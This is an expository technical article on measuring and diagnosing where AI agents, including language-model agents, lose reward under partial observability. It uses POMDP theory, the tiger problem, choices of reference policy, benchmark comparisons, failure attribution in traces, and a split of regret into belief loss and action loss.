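# Diagnosing where AI agents fall short of optimal decisions under partial observability

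## What an agent must do when it cannot see the whole state

An agent acts under partial observability when it cannot see some of the facts that determine its results. For example, a card player cannot see the other players' hands, and a software agent looking for a bug has read only some of the files. Researchers call the unseen facts the hidden state, and they judge the agent by the reward it collects while acting on incomplete and sometimes misleading observations. If the agent collects less reward than it could have, researchers cannot tell why from the shortfall alone.

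Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot finding its way around a large office building. It sometimes fails to move, or overshoots, and its sensors sometimes report a corner where there is a corridor. If it ends up at the wrong door, it may have lost the record of its earlier turns, drawn the wrong conclusion from its sensor readings, or driven past a sign without reading it. It may also have located itself correctly and still turned the wrong way. The wrong turn looks the same to an onlooker in each case, but each cause needs a different fix. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, make this point about a language model in a grid world that it can see in full, where a bad move can come from misreading the state, preferring the wrong outcome, or failing to turn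 sound information into action. When part of the state is hidden, poor memory and poor information gathering are also possible causes.

### The model and its vocabulary

The standard mathematical model here is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, pictures it as a frog jumping between lily pads in fog. The frog is unsure which pad it is on, and can gather information before it jumps. A POMDP has these parts:

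- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- A, the set of actions open to the agent;
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- Ω, the set of observations the agent can receive;
- O(o | s′, a), the probability that the agent observes o after action a has led to state s′;
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

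"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The modeller also specifies how likely each starting state is and, for tasks with no fixed end, a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Monahan points out that the theory assumes the decision maker knows all these quantities and is uncertain only about the current state. That is a strong assumption outside textbook problems. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) nevertheless applies the model to language model agents in navigation and web tasks, where the agent acts on its current observation and the record of the interaction so far.

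That record is the history. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, write it as hₜ = (a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the alternating sequence of actions and observations. A policy is a rule that selects an action, given a history or some summary of it. To say how badly a policy does, one needs another to compare it with. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, define regret relative to a stated policy as the difference in total expected reward:

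Regret(π) = V(π_ref) − V(π)

where V is expected total reward, π is the agent's policy and π_ref is the reference policy. The number changes with the reference. A fair one is the best policy that receives only the observations the agent receives, since nobody can ask an agent to act on facts it had no way to learn. "Regret" without further qualification means regret relative to that policy.

### The belief and the Bayes filter

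Histories multiply quickly. With three actions and two observations there are more than 60 million different histories of ten steps, so a table of the best action for each is hopeless. The belief, written b(s), replaces the history with a probability for each state the world might now be in. The Bayes filter computes the correct belief one step at a time. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

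b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | b, a)

The sum is the prediction step, which moves probability to the states the action may have led to. Multiplying by O is the correction step, which gives more weight to states that make the actual observation likely. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate both steps with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival; the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and the agent stays where it is if a wall blocks it. The agent starts by assigning probability 1/3 to each of the other cells, then moves east and does not see the goal. Prediction gives 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four cells. Not seeing the goal rules out the third cell, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0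 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without the goal, the fourth cell has probability 0.736, even though the agent has seen only cells that look alike.

Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an earlier version of their algorithm omitted the prediction step by mistake, which produces a wrong belief whenever the state can change between observations.

### Why the belief is enough

If two different histories lead to the same belief, the best plan for one is also the best plan for the other. Any action has the same expected immediate reward in both cases, Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). Each possible next observation also has the same probability in both cases, because that probability depends on the past only through the belief. Once the observation arrives, the filter returns the same new belief, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient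 statistic. Monahan credits Striebel with the proof for a wide class of control problems. At about the same time, Aoki and Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, were formulating POMDPs in control theory.

Sufficiency turns the original problem into an ordinary, fully observed one whose states are beliefs. The best achievable value from belief b satisfies

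V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

where b′ is the belief that the filter returns after a and o. The second term is what makes information valuable: an action that earns nothing now can still be the best one if it leads to beliefs on which the agent can act well.

The result depends on the agent tracking the whole probability distribution over states. As Kaelbling and colleagues explain, the most probable state is a poorer summary because it omits how unsure the agent is, and a robot should ask for directions if it is lost but drive on if it is confident of its location. The result also depends on a correct model, since a filter with the wrong probabilities returns the wrong belief. A cruder memory is sometimes enough for an agent to act well, so the result does not show that an agent must maintain a belief.

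One easily tested consequence is that an agent has no reason to treat two histories differently if they give the same belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that language models generally do treat them differently, because the model receives a transcript, and transcripts with the same implications can differ in order, length and formatting.

### Four jobs

Kaelbling and colleagues divide an agent into a state estimator, which maintains the belief, and a policy, which maps the belief to an action. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) makes much the same division for language model agents that must acquire missing information, calling the two parts belief tracking and action selection. For diagnosis, it helps to divide each part again. Maintaining a belief involves remembering, or keeping the evidence (or a belief that already includes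 it) until it is needed, and updating, or changing the belief by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Acting on a belief involves gathering information when it is worth what the agent gives up to get it, and choosing the action with the best expected result.

*SMMBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, gives a rough idea of the mix of such faults in practice. It used GPT-4.1 to sort 600 sampled failures. In most, the agent had not retrieved the evidence it needed from memory. In others, it had relevant evidence but combined it wrongly or relied on an outdated record. In a smaller group, it failed to turn what it remembered into a correct action. The sorting depends on one model's judgement of other systems' errors, and the counts do not show how serious each kind of failure was.

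Gathering information and choosing actions overlap. A POMDP does not separate actions that change the world from actions that yield information, and most actions do some of both. For example, a robot that drives into a wall learns that the route is a dead end. In the problem that follows, one action only gathers information, which makes it easier to tell gathering and choosing apart.

### The tiger problem

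Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent facing two closed doors. A tiger is behind one door and a reward is behind the other, with each arrangement equally likely. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the safe door and a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, for a penalty of 1. It then hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 or from the other side with probability 0.15. Once the agent opens a door, the problem resets and the tiger is placed behind a random door. Chattopadhayay and Halder use this nearly thirty-year-old problem in 2026 to test language model agents.

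Suppose the agent listens once and hears a growl on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing, and the correction step gives the probability that the tiger is on the left:

0.85 × 0.5 ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

A second growl on the left raises it to

0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 ÷ 0.745 = 0.970

A growl on the right would instead have cancelled the first and returned the belief to 0.5. Each growl multiplies the odds in favour of its own side by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, so only the difference between the two counts matters. An agent need not store the probability itself. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) works the same example with a particle filter, a collection of sampled guesses about the tiger's position. After one growl on the left, roughly 85% of the guesses place the tiger there.

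Now suppose one step remains, on which the agent may open a door or pay 1 to listen. Let p be the probability that the door it would open is safe. Opening is worth

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

*Convex Is Back* (2025) gives the general rule for this last step, which is to open only if the expected reward of opening exceeds that of listening. Listening has a reward of −1, so opening is better only if 110p − 100 > −1, which means p > 0.90. Between 0.90 and about 0.909, the agent expects to lose by opening, but less than it loses by listening.

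| Evidence before the last step | p | Value of opening | Value of listening | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growl | 0.5 | −45 | −1 | Listen |
| One growl | 0.85 | −6.5 | −1 | Listen |
| Two agreeing growls | 0.970 | 6.7 | −1 | Open |
| Three agreeing growls | 0.995 | 9.4 | −1 | Open |

An agent that opens a door after one growl therefore has a regret of 5.5, the difference between −1 and −6.5, even though it will find the safe door 85 times in 100. An agent that opens after two agreeing growls has no regret, but it will still meet the tiger about 3 times in 100. Regret compares expected values because a single outcome is weak evidence of the quality of a decision.

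The table also shows that different faults can lead to the same action. After a single growl, an agent that believes 0.99 when the evidence supports 0.85 opens the door. So does an agent that believes 0.85 but ignores the size of the penalty. Both lose 5.5, and an observer can't tell from the action alone whether the agent updated its belief badly or chose badly given that belief. An agent that has heard two agreeing growls but forgotten one errs in the other direction. It believes 0.85 and listens, which is worth −1, when opening the door is worth 6.7, so its regret is 7.7.

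Gathering information matters when more steps remain. With three steps, no discounting and no evidence yet, the best plan is to listen twice and then open a door if the growls agree, which happens with probability 0.745. If they disagree, the agent listens again. The plan's expected value is 2.72. An agent that opens a door at once has an expected reward of −45 from that step, and then has too few steps left to do better than listen twice, for a total of −47. Its regret is 49.72. In the best plan, the first growl is valuable only because a second can follow, since no single growl lifts p above 0.90.

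For the version without a fixed end, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the optimal policy is to listen until one side has two more growls than the other, then open the opposite door. An agent can follow this rule by counting growls, without representing any probability. When they lowered the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rose from two growls to five, so an agent with less reliable hearing also needs a longer memory.

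### Where the method comes from

Comparing an agent with the best possible use of the same evidence is a method from the study of perception, where it is called ideal observer analysis. Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, traces its first use in vision to Rose in 1942 and de Vries in 1943, who calculated how faint a spot of light could be before even a perfect detector would miss it. Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, date its modern form to the signal detection theory of the 1950s. That theory separated an observer's sensitivity to a signal from the criterion, which is the amount of evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. In the tiger problem, sensitivity corresponds to how well the agent tells a left-hand tiger from a right-hand one, and the criterion corresponds to whether it waits for 0.90 before it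 opens a door.

People usually perform worse than an ideal observer, and Geisler thinks this is one reason vision researchers paid the theory less attention than it deserved. He answers that an ideal observer describes the physical limits on performance and was never meant as a model of people. Researchers learn from how people depart from the ideal, as Gold, Abbey and colleagues (2009) also stress in *Ideal Observers and Efficiency*. Geisler's own contribution was to apply the ideal observer at different stages of the visual pathway. If an ideal observer does well with the light that enters the eye and worse with the signals that leave the receptors, the difference measures what is lost in between.

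The same logic applies to correcting an artificial agent one component at a time, but an early mistake can change the evidence the agent receives at every later step. This is because an agent in a POMDP partly determines what it observes, whereas in Geisler's laboratory tasks the experimenter decides what the observer sees.

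## Choosing the optimal policy to compare the agent with

Geisler could give his ideal observer the same light that entered a person's eye. An agent that chooses where to look leaves the researcher with a harder decision, which is what the reference policy may know. The same run can look disastrous against one reference and faultless against another. These are the usual candidates:

| Reference policy | What it may use | What a shortfall against it contains |
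|---|---|---|
| Full information | The hidden state at every step | Missing information and poor decisions, mixed together |
| Hindsight optimum | The hidden state and all later chance events | Missing information, poor decisions and bad luck |
| Fair, with the true model | Observations and the true probabilities | Poor decisions, and gaps in the task description |
| Fair, with the task description only | Observations and whatever the description states | Poor decisions |
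| Optimum under a limit | Observations, within the agent's memory or computing budget | Decisions worse than the limit forces on the agent |
| Floor | No observations, or one crude rule | Harm from the way the agent used its evidence |

Full information and hindsight differ only when the reward still depends on chance once the hidden state is known. In the tiger problem it doesn't, since anyone who knows where the tiger is earns 10 every time. But suppose a shop manager knows that tomorrow's demand is equally likely to be 10 or 30 units. Any order between 10 and 30 units will miss the actual demand by 10 units on average, so even a manager with perfect judgement would look mistaken compared with a hindsight optimum that orders the exact number.

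POMDP theory normally takes the true probabilities as given, as Monahan pointed out, but an agent may have received only a description in words. Suppose the instructions for the tiger problem state that hearing is "usually right", and a researcher translates this as an even chance that its reliability is 0.85 or 0.65. Two growls on the left then give a probability that the tiger is there of

½(0.85² + 0.65²) ÷ [½(0.85² + 0.65²) + ½(0.15² + 0.35²)] = 0.5725 ÷ 0.645 = 0.888

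This is below 0.90, so with one step left the best action is to listen. If the true reliability is 0.85, listening loses 7.7 against a reference that knows the reliability, and nothing against a reference that has only the instructions. The loss of 7.7 is therefore due to the vague description. But to build a reference from the instructions, someone has to turn words into probabilities, and two researchers may do it differently. For *STOCKTAKE*, a simulated stock-ordering task, Deb and Krishnan (2026) preferred the true model and disclosed the asymmetry. Their reference receives the agent's observations but knows probabilities that the language models learn about only in words.

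A limit on memory can matter just as much. An agent that remembers only the latest growl can never be more than 85% sure where the tiger is, so its best policy over three steps is to listen every time. Its expected total reward is then −3, compared with 2.72 for the best policy without the limit.

Always listening is also a natural floor for the tiger problem, because it doesn't use the growls. With one step left, an agent that opens a door after a single growl does worse than this floor. Deb and Krishnan rescale their results so that the floor scores 0 and the fair reference scores 1. This scale is unreliable where the two policies earn about the same, as they do after a single growl, because it divides by the difference between them.

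### The loss that no agent could avoid

The case of a single growl, with p = 0.85 and one step left, shows how much the choice of reference matters. A full-information policy opens the safe door and earns 10. The fair reference listens and earns −1. The agent that opens the likelier door expects −6.5. Its gap to full information therefore splits in two:

10 − (−6.5) = [10 − (−1)] + [−1 − (−6.5)]

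16.5 = 11 + 5.5

The agent fell 16.5 short of the full-information policy. No agent that had heard only one growl could have avoided 11 of that loss, and the other 5.5 is regret. A researcher who had only the full-information figure would overstate the agent's failure threefold. Over three steps, the full-information policy earns 30 because it opens a safe door each time, while the fair reference earns 2.72, so even a flawless agent would fall 27.28 short of the full-information policy.

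Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, give an exact formula for the case of two hidden states and two actions, where each action is best in one of the states. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the states, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ the losses from taking the wrong action in each. The action that suits state 1 is wrong with probability p₂, so its expected loss is p₂Δ₂. The action that suits state 2 has an expected loss of p₁Δ₁. The agent can do no better than choose the smaller:

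unavoidable loss = min(p₁Δ₁, p₂Δ₂)

Choosing at random between the actions doesn't help, because an average of two losses is never below the smaller one.

If the agent in the tiger problem had to open a door, both Δs would be 110, the difference between 10 and −100, and the unavoidable loss would be min(0.85 × 110, 0.15 × 110) = 16.5. Opening the door more likely to be safe would then be the best choice, with no regret. Because the agent can listen instead, 5.5 of that loss is regret.

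With more than two actions, the formula gives only a lower bound, and each Δ must be the loss from the least costly wrong action in that state. Here that action is listening, which earns 11 less than opening the safe door, so the bound is min(0.85 × 11, 0.15 × 11) = 1.65, well below the true figure of 11. The formula extends more easily to many hidden states with two actions. For each action, one adds up its advantage over the other in the states where it is better, weighted by their probabilities, and then takes the smaller total.

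Ambiguity doesn't reduce the agent's expected reward when one action is best in every state consistent with the evidence. For example, an agent that knows which door hides the tiger loses no reward by not knowing whether the tiger is asleep. But ambiguity can reduce expected reward even when the agent is indifferent between actions. At p = 0.5, opening either door has an expected value of −45, which is 55 less than the agent would expect with full information.

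Meng and colleagues measured how often ambiguity matters in a physics simulation. An object's hidden orientation had two mirror-image possibilities that fitted the same observed positions, and the policy had to choose between two movement programmes to finish near a goal. Each of two test sets contained 38,400 combinations of history and goal, half of them ambiguous by design. The two orientations called for different actions in 27% of the ambiguous combinations in one set and 30% in the other. In the other ambiguous combinations, a policy could be entirely unsure of the orientation and lose nothing. These rates depend on the goals and movements in the simulation, but they show that the harm from an error in belief depends on whether the best action changes with the hidden orientation.

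### Whose observations the reference receives

A fair reference policy receives "the same observations" as the agent, but this can mean two things when actions affect what the agent observes. The researcher can find the best decision given the observations the agent collected, or run the reference from the start and let it collect its own. Suppose a software agent looking for a bug reads three files, none of which contains it, and then guesses where it is. A reference limited to those files may guess no better, while one that chooses its own files might have opened the right one.

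In the three-step tiger problem, an agent that opens a door immediately has no evidence about where the tiger is, so a reference policy limited to the same information could not have picked a better door. A reference policy that collects its own evidence listens first and earns 49.72 more on average. The two comparisons agree if the researcher values each action by everything it leads to, including later observations. The researcher then assigns the whole 49.72 loss to the first step, where the agent gives up the chance to listen before choosing. In general, the expected losses computed this way along the agent's own record add up to its total regret.

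Some tasks avoid the problem by design. Deb and Krishnan fix the hidden events and their symptoms before the run begins, so the agent's orders change what each event costs but not the weekly evidence about it.

### Two benchmarks with privileged references

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in charge of a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days. The models set prices, decide what to put on the shelves, and order each of 96 products from one of five suppliers. They cannot see a supplier's quality, but they can look up return rates and customer reviews. GPT-5.5 finished with a net worth of 24,351, the highest of the seven models. The paper's reference policy, which it calls an "oracle", finished with 131,510.

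The oracle reads supplier quality and the effect of each news event directly from the simulator. It always buys from the supplier with the best quality and uses price only to break ties. A model has to infer quality from what customers return and write. The oracle also has no limits on prompt length or memory, and it acted on 38 products a day, while no model managed more than 8. The gap of 107,159 therefore reflects information the models lack and practical limits, as well as poor decisions. Deb and Krishnan object to privileged references because they combine an agent's lack of knowledge and its failure to act on what it knows in a single number. Zhang and colleagues state that their oracle is not optimal, so a better policy with the same privileges could widen the gap.

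Their other measurements help a little. GPT-5.5 had looked up every kind of evidence the researchers considered necessary before 97% of its orders and price changes, while Grok 4.3 never had. Skipped queries therefore probably don't explain most of GPT-5.5's poor orders and prices, though this measurement doesn't cover products it overlooked altogether. GPT-5.5's prices were on average 18% away from the most profitable level according to past sales and costs, compared with 2% for the oracle. The comparison is fair because the models can look up that data.

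Supplier choice is harder to interpret. Across all the model runs, 56% of order lines went to the cheapest supplier and 22% to the highest-quality one. The models seem to prefer low prices, but because they have to estimate quality, they would sometimes miss the best supplier even if they reasoned perfectly. Zhang and colleagues describe their failure analysis as diagnostic rather than causal. A researcher could separate the causes better by running the oracle's rule a second time, with quality estimated from returns and reviews. The difference between the two runs would show how much the rule benefits from access to the hidden quality scores.

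*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2025) compares models with a hindsight optimum. In one of its inventory tasks, a model places a series of orders without knowing future demand or delivery times. The researchers then use the actual demand and delivery dates to work out what each order should have been, and compute the distance between the two series (the square root of the summed squared differences). The distance was 467 for GPT-4.1 and 608 for Qwen-2.5-72B, although both ran out of stock in about a quarter of the periods.

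The measure distinguishes models with similar stockout results, but it does not show how much either could improve, because even a perfect planner without foresight would have a distance above zero, and the benchmark does not report that distance. The distance also does not measure cost, since an order 10 units too large counts the same as one 10 units too small, even if running out of stock is much more expensive than storing the surplus.

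For a single-period task in the same benchmark, Zhao and colleagues compute the best order from the probability distribution of demand. An agent that knows this distribution can find the best order without knowing what demand will be. A shortfall is therefore evidence of a poor decision, because the best order doesn't depend on luck or hidden facts. GPT-4.1 moved about 60% of the way from average demand to the best order, and GPT-4o hardly moved from average demand.

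### When nobody can compute the optimum

Few tasks are small enough to solve exactly. A researcher can still bound the regret, because the best fair policy does at least as well as any fair policy that someone can actually run, and no better than full information:

V(any fair policy) − V(agent) ≤ regret ≤ V(full information) − V(agent)

For the agent that opens a door after one growl, a researcher could conclude without solving the problem that the regret lies between 5.5 and 16.5, knowing that listening earns −1 and full information earns 10. A better approximate policy raises the lower limit.

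Deb and Krishnan use an approximation of this kind, which samples about 200 possible futures and picks whichever of a few candidate actions does best across them. The language models beat it in 33 of the 196 runs that could be scored. A model can win a single run by luck, but it can also win because the policy considers only a few actions and misses a better one. The researchers suggest adding a clairvoyant policy to bound how far their reference could be from the optimum.

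Another approach is to build a small replica of the task. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) designed a grid game in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*. The agent sees a five-by-five window of squares, sometimes with errors, and uses energy to see further. It must collect keys and reach a door while hazards spread and its own movements become less reliable. The researchers can switch on these complications one at a time, but they ran only five games for each such setting.

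They compare the models with one another rather than with an optimal policy. On the largest grid, which was 10×10, Gemini 3 Pro did best, winning 38% of its 50 games. This win rate doesn't show how many of the lost games a perfect player with the same observations would have won. A diagnosis needs that figure, and the designers of a replica are well placed to estimate it because they know all its rules and probabilities. Even then, the result may not apply to the larger task that the game imitates.

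### Labelling failures in traces

Researchers without a simulator or an optimal policy can still read the trace, the log of what the agent observed, wrote and did. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks. It divides failures into faults in planning and action, faults in monitoring, and faults in judging the outcome, and links each type to skills such as keeping track of the state. Some patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families, which helps when deciding what to train.

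Such categories do not always match the four jobs of remembering, updating, gathering information and choosing. For example, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a category for failures in which the model's input lacked essential information. The agent may never have looked for that information, or may have found it and then lost it.

A label also doesn't show how much a failure affected the run. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run. Only one in each run counted as critical. The agent later repaired 62% of the others. Another 7% stayed uncorrected but did no harm. For example, one agent counted two search results instead of four, but no later decision depended on the number. Counting errors by category would give all of these the same weight as the error that made the run fail.

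Reading only failed runs also creates bias. An agent that opens a door after one growl usually finds the safe one, so most of these decisions are missing from the failed runs, though they are just as bad as the ones that fail. An agent that rightly opens a door after two agreeing growls sometimes finds the tiger, and a reader who assumes that a mistake caused every failure will look for one that isn't there.

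The usual definition of the critical error makes this worse. Qi and colleagues define it as the earliest step at which a correct action, followed by correct play, would have turned failure into success. Opening the other door would have done that, so the definition compares the agent with a hindsight optimum unless the annotator judges "correct" by what the agent could have known.

Automated labelling also introduces errors. The most recent measurements are in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., October 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs with human labels. The models found the step that caused the failure in 43% to 52% of short traces (9 steps on average) and 25% to 39% of long ones (29 steps on average). They identified which of several cooperating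 agents was responsible in 57% to 82% of cases.

Specialised methods do not solve the problem. The best combination in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the right step half the time. Qi and colleagues' method averaged 34% over seven sets of traces, and 24% on programming tasks with about 120 steps each.

The human labels are part of the difficulty. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 cases from Who&When and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. In some runs the agent had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. More generally, any one of several corrections may be enough to rescue a run. Ma and colleagues therefore treat a label as a hypothesis, which they test by changing the suspected step, running the system again from that point, and checking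 whether the result improves.

A single improved result is weak evidence, because language model agents can behave differently each time. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reran 536 failed tasks from the beginning with no correction, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the original failure recurred only 68% of the time. The figure rose to 81% when the recorded steps before a chosen point were held fixed and only the rest were rerun. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes ReplayRCA, a method that adds a further control. It restores the run to the same point and compares the changed action with a repeat of the original one as a placebo. Repeated many times, this comparison can quantify a label as the difference in average reward between the two actions.

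The measured regret still depends on what the researcher restores. If every replay keeps the tiger behind the same door as in the failed run, opening that door always earns −100 and listening earns −1, so the regret appears to be 99. To recover the true regret of 5.5, the researcher has to redraw the tiger's position for each replay, using the probabilities that the agent's evidence supported.

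## Splitting the loss of one decision into belief error and action error

An agent that opens a door after one growl has a regret of 5.5, whether it overestimated the evidence or ignored the size of the penalty. To tell these faults apart, a researcher needs to know what the agent believed when it chose, and the simplest way to find out is to ask it. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's answer to split the regret of a single decision into two parts.

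Let p* be the correct belief and p̂ the belief the agent reports. The split involves three actions:

- a*, the best action if p* is correct;
- a(p̂), the best action if the report is correct;
- â, the action the agent takes.

Write Q(a, p) for the expected reward of action a if the belief p is correct. Then

Regret = Q(a*, p*) − Q(â, p*)

= [Q(a*, p*) − Q(a(p̂), p*)] + [Q(a(p̂), p*) − Q(â, p*)]

The first bracket is the belief loss, which is what the agent would lose by doing exactly what its report implies. The second is the action loss, which Sun and colleagues call the "optimization residual". Both brackets value the actions under the correct belief, because that belief determines what the agent can expect to earn.

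The equation holds for any report, even a random number, because the middle term cancels. The two parts are informative about the agent only if its report resembles the belief it acted on. Sun and colleagues do not assume this resemblance.

Belief loss is never negative, because no action beats a* when p* is correct. Action loss can be negative when the report is wrong, because a(p̂) may then not be the best action, and the agent can do better by ignoring the report.

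In the tiger problem with one step left and a single growl, p* is 0.85. Listening is worth −1 and opening the likelier door is worth −6.5. Opening would be the better choice if the reported belief were above 0.90.

| Report | Action taken | Action the report implies | Belief loss | Action loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Open | Open | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 0.85 | Open | Listen | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
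| 0.95 | Listen | Open | 5.5 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | Listen | Listen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the two agents that open the door, the first needs better beliefs and the second needs to weigh the penalty properly. The agent that reports 0.95 and listens makes the best choice despite its report. It may have chosen using a more accurate belief than the one it reported, or it may be so cautious that it listens whatever it believes. The split can't distinguish these explanations. The agent that reports 0.75 has a belief just as far from the correct value of 0.85, but this error causes no loss because listening is best at both values.

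Negative values also make averages misleading. Suppose an agent reports 0.85 and opens in half of its decisions, and reports 0.95 and listens in the other half. Its average regret and average belief loss are both 2.75. It never takes the action its report implies, yet its average action loss is zero, the same as for an agent that always acts on its beliefs. Researchers should therefore also count how often the action matches the report, as Sun and colleagues do.

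### Two other ways to divide the loss

Okcu and colleagues value actions under the agent's own belief instead of the correct one. They decode this belief from the model's internal activations and infer from its choices how much it values each state. Their "belief-action gap" is the difference in value between the best action under that belief and the action taken. It can't be negative, because no action is worth more than the best one under the same belief. The agent that reports 0.95 and listens would have a gap of +5.5, since at 0.95 opening appears to be worth 4.5 and listening −1. Its action loss is −5.5. The gap measures how inconsistent the action is with the agent's belief, but we need action loss to tell whether that inconsistency made the decision worse.

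They also compute how much the agent would expect to gain, given its own beliefs and preferences, from learning the true state before choosing. Over 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in a grid world, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, but the value of learning the state rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The model's actions became more consistent with the decoded belief even though that belief became less certain. These figures are in units of the model's inferred preferences, so they can't be converted into lost reward.

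An earlier way to split the loss, developed for people making decisions from charts, doesn't require them to report their beliefs. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) measure how often each state occurs when a person takes a given action, then calculate what a rational agent could earn if it knew only that action. They define belief loss as the difference between what a rational agent could earn from the chart itself and this amount. It measures how much the person loses because their choices don't reflect all of the chart's information. The rest is optimization loss, the difference between what the rational agent could earn from knowing the person's actions and what the person earned.

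Wu and colleagues' definition can classify the same mistake differently. Suppose an agent hears two growls from one side, concludes that the tiger is on the other side, and opens the door the growls came from. The tiger is behind that door with probability 0.970, so the agent loses about 103 on average. If the agent reports its mistaken belief, Sun and colleagues' split counts the whole amount as belief loss. Under Wu and colleagues' definition it is all optimization loss, because anyone who knew of the agent's habit could infer the growls from its choice and open the other door. Wu and colleagues also note that their method is less useful when there are few actions, since many different beliefs then lead to the same choice, and they suggest asking for beliefs directly in such cases.

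### How much a wrong belief can cost

With two states and two sensible actions, the belief loss is zero if the reported and correct beliefs are on the same side of the threshold at which the best action changes. Otherwise, it depends only on the distance from the correct belief to the threshold. In the tiger problem, if the correct belief is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.90, this loss is 110 × (0.90 − 0.85) = 5.5. Reports of 0.91 and 0.99 give the same loss because both lead the agent to open the same door.

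For larger problems it helps to have a general limit. Total variation distance measures how far apart two beliefs are, by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities and halving the total. With two states it is simply the difference between the two probabilities of either state. The limit follows from writing belief loss as the sum of three changes:

[Q(a*, p*) − Q(a*, p̂)] + [Q(a*, p̂) − Q(a(p̂), p̂)] + [Q(a(p̂), p̂) − Q(a(p̂), p*)]

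The middle bracket is zero or negative, because a(p̂) is the best action under p̂. Each of the other brackets compares the same action under two beliefs. That difference can't exceed the payoff range (the best possible payoff minus the worst) multiplied by the total variation distance. So

belief loss ≤ 2 × payoff range × total variation distance

The payoff range in the tiger problem is 110, and reports of 0.95 and 0.75 are both 0.10 away from the correct belief. The limit is therefore 22 for both, but the actual loss is 5.5 for the report of 0.95 and 0 for the report of 0.75. For the report of 0.95, the three brackets are 0, −5.5 and 11. The first is zero because listening costs 1 wherever the tiger is. The second is negative because the agent's reported belief is well past the threshold for opening, so opening looks clearly better to it than listening.

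No tighter limit holds without further information about the task. For example, suppose a bet pays 10 for naming the winning door and nothing otherwise. If the correct probability for the left door is 0.55 and the agent reports 0.499, it names the right-hand door and loses 1.0 in expected payoff, just under the limit of 1.02.

The threshold rule also shows when ordinary accuracy is the right measure of a belief. Suppose the agent will face a yes-or-no decision, but the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Scale the costs of the two possible mistakes so that they add up to 1. Only thresholds between p̂ and p* cause a loss, and each causes a loss equal to its distance from p*. The average over all thresholds is

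(p̂ − p*)² ÷ 2

Half the squared error is thus the expected belief loss for someone who doesn't yet know which decision they will use the belief for. Sun and colleagues use the same link between squared error and thresholds to compare the beliefs models report with the beliefs their decisions imply.

### Judging beliefs by the decisions they lead to

When the decision is known in advance, squared error and other distances can rank beliefs in the wrong order. Poupart and Boutilier (2000) argued this in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* for agents that have to simplify their beliefs because there are too many states to track. Researchers had chosen simplifications that stayed close to the correct belief as measured by KL divergence, which penalises giving low probability to states that are likely under the correct belief. Poupart and Boutilier proposed choosing the simplification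 that loses the least reward, and called this value-directed approximation.

The example is a factory in which one machine, equally likely to be faulty or sound, stamps four parts. A faulty machine spoils each of the first two parts with probability 0.8 and each of the last two with probability 0.1. For a sound machine, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05. The agent decides separately whether to process each of the first two parts. Processing a part earns 8 if it is good and nothing if it is spoiled, and rejecting it earns 4. The last two parts go through another machine together. Processing them earns 16 if both are good, 8 if one is, and −2,000 if neither is. Rejecting them earns 3.3.

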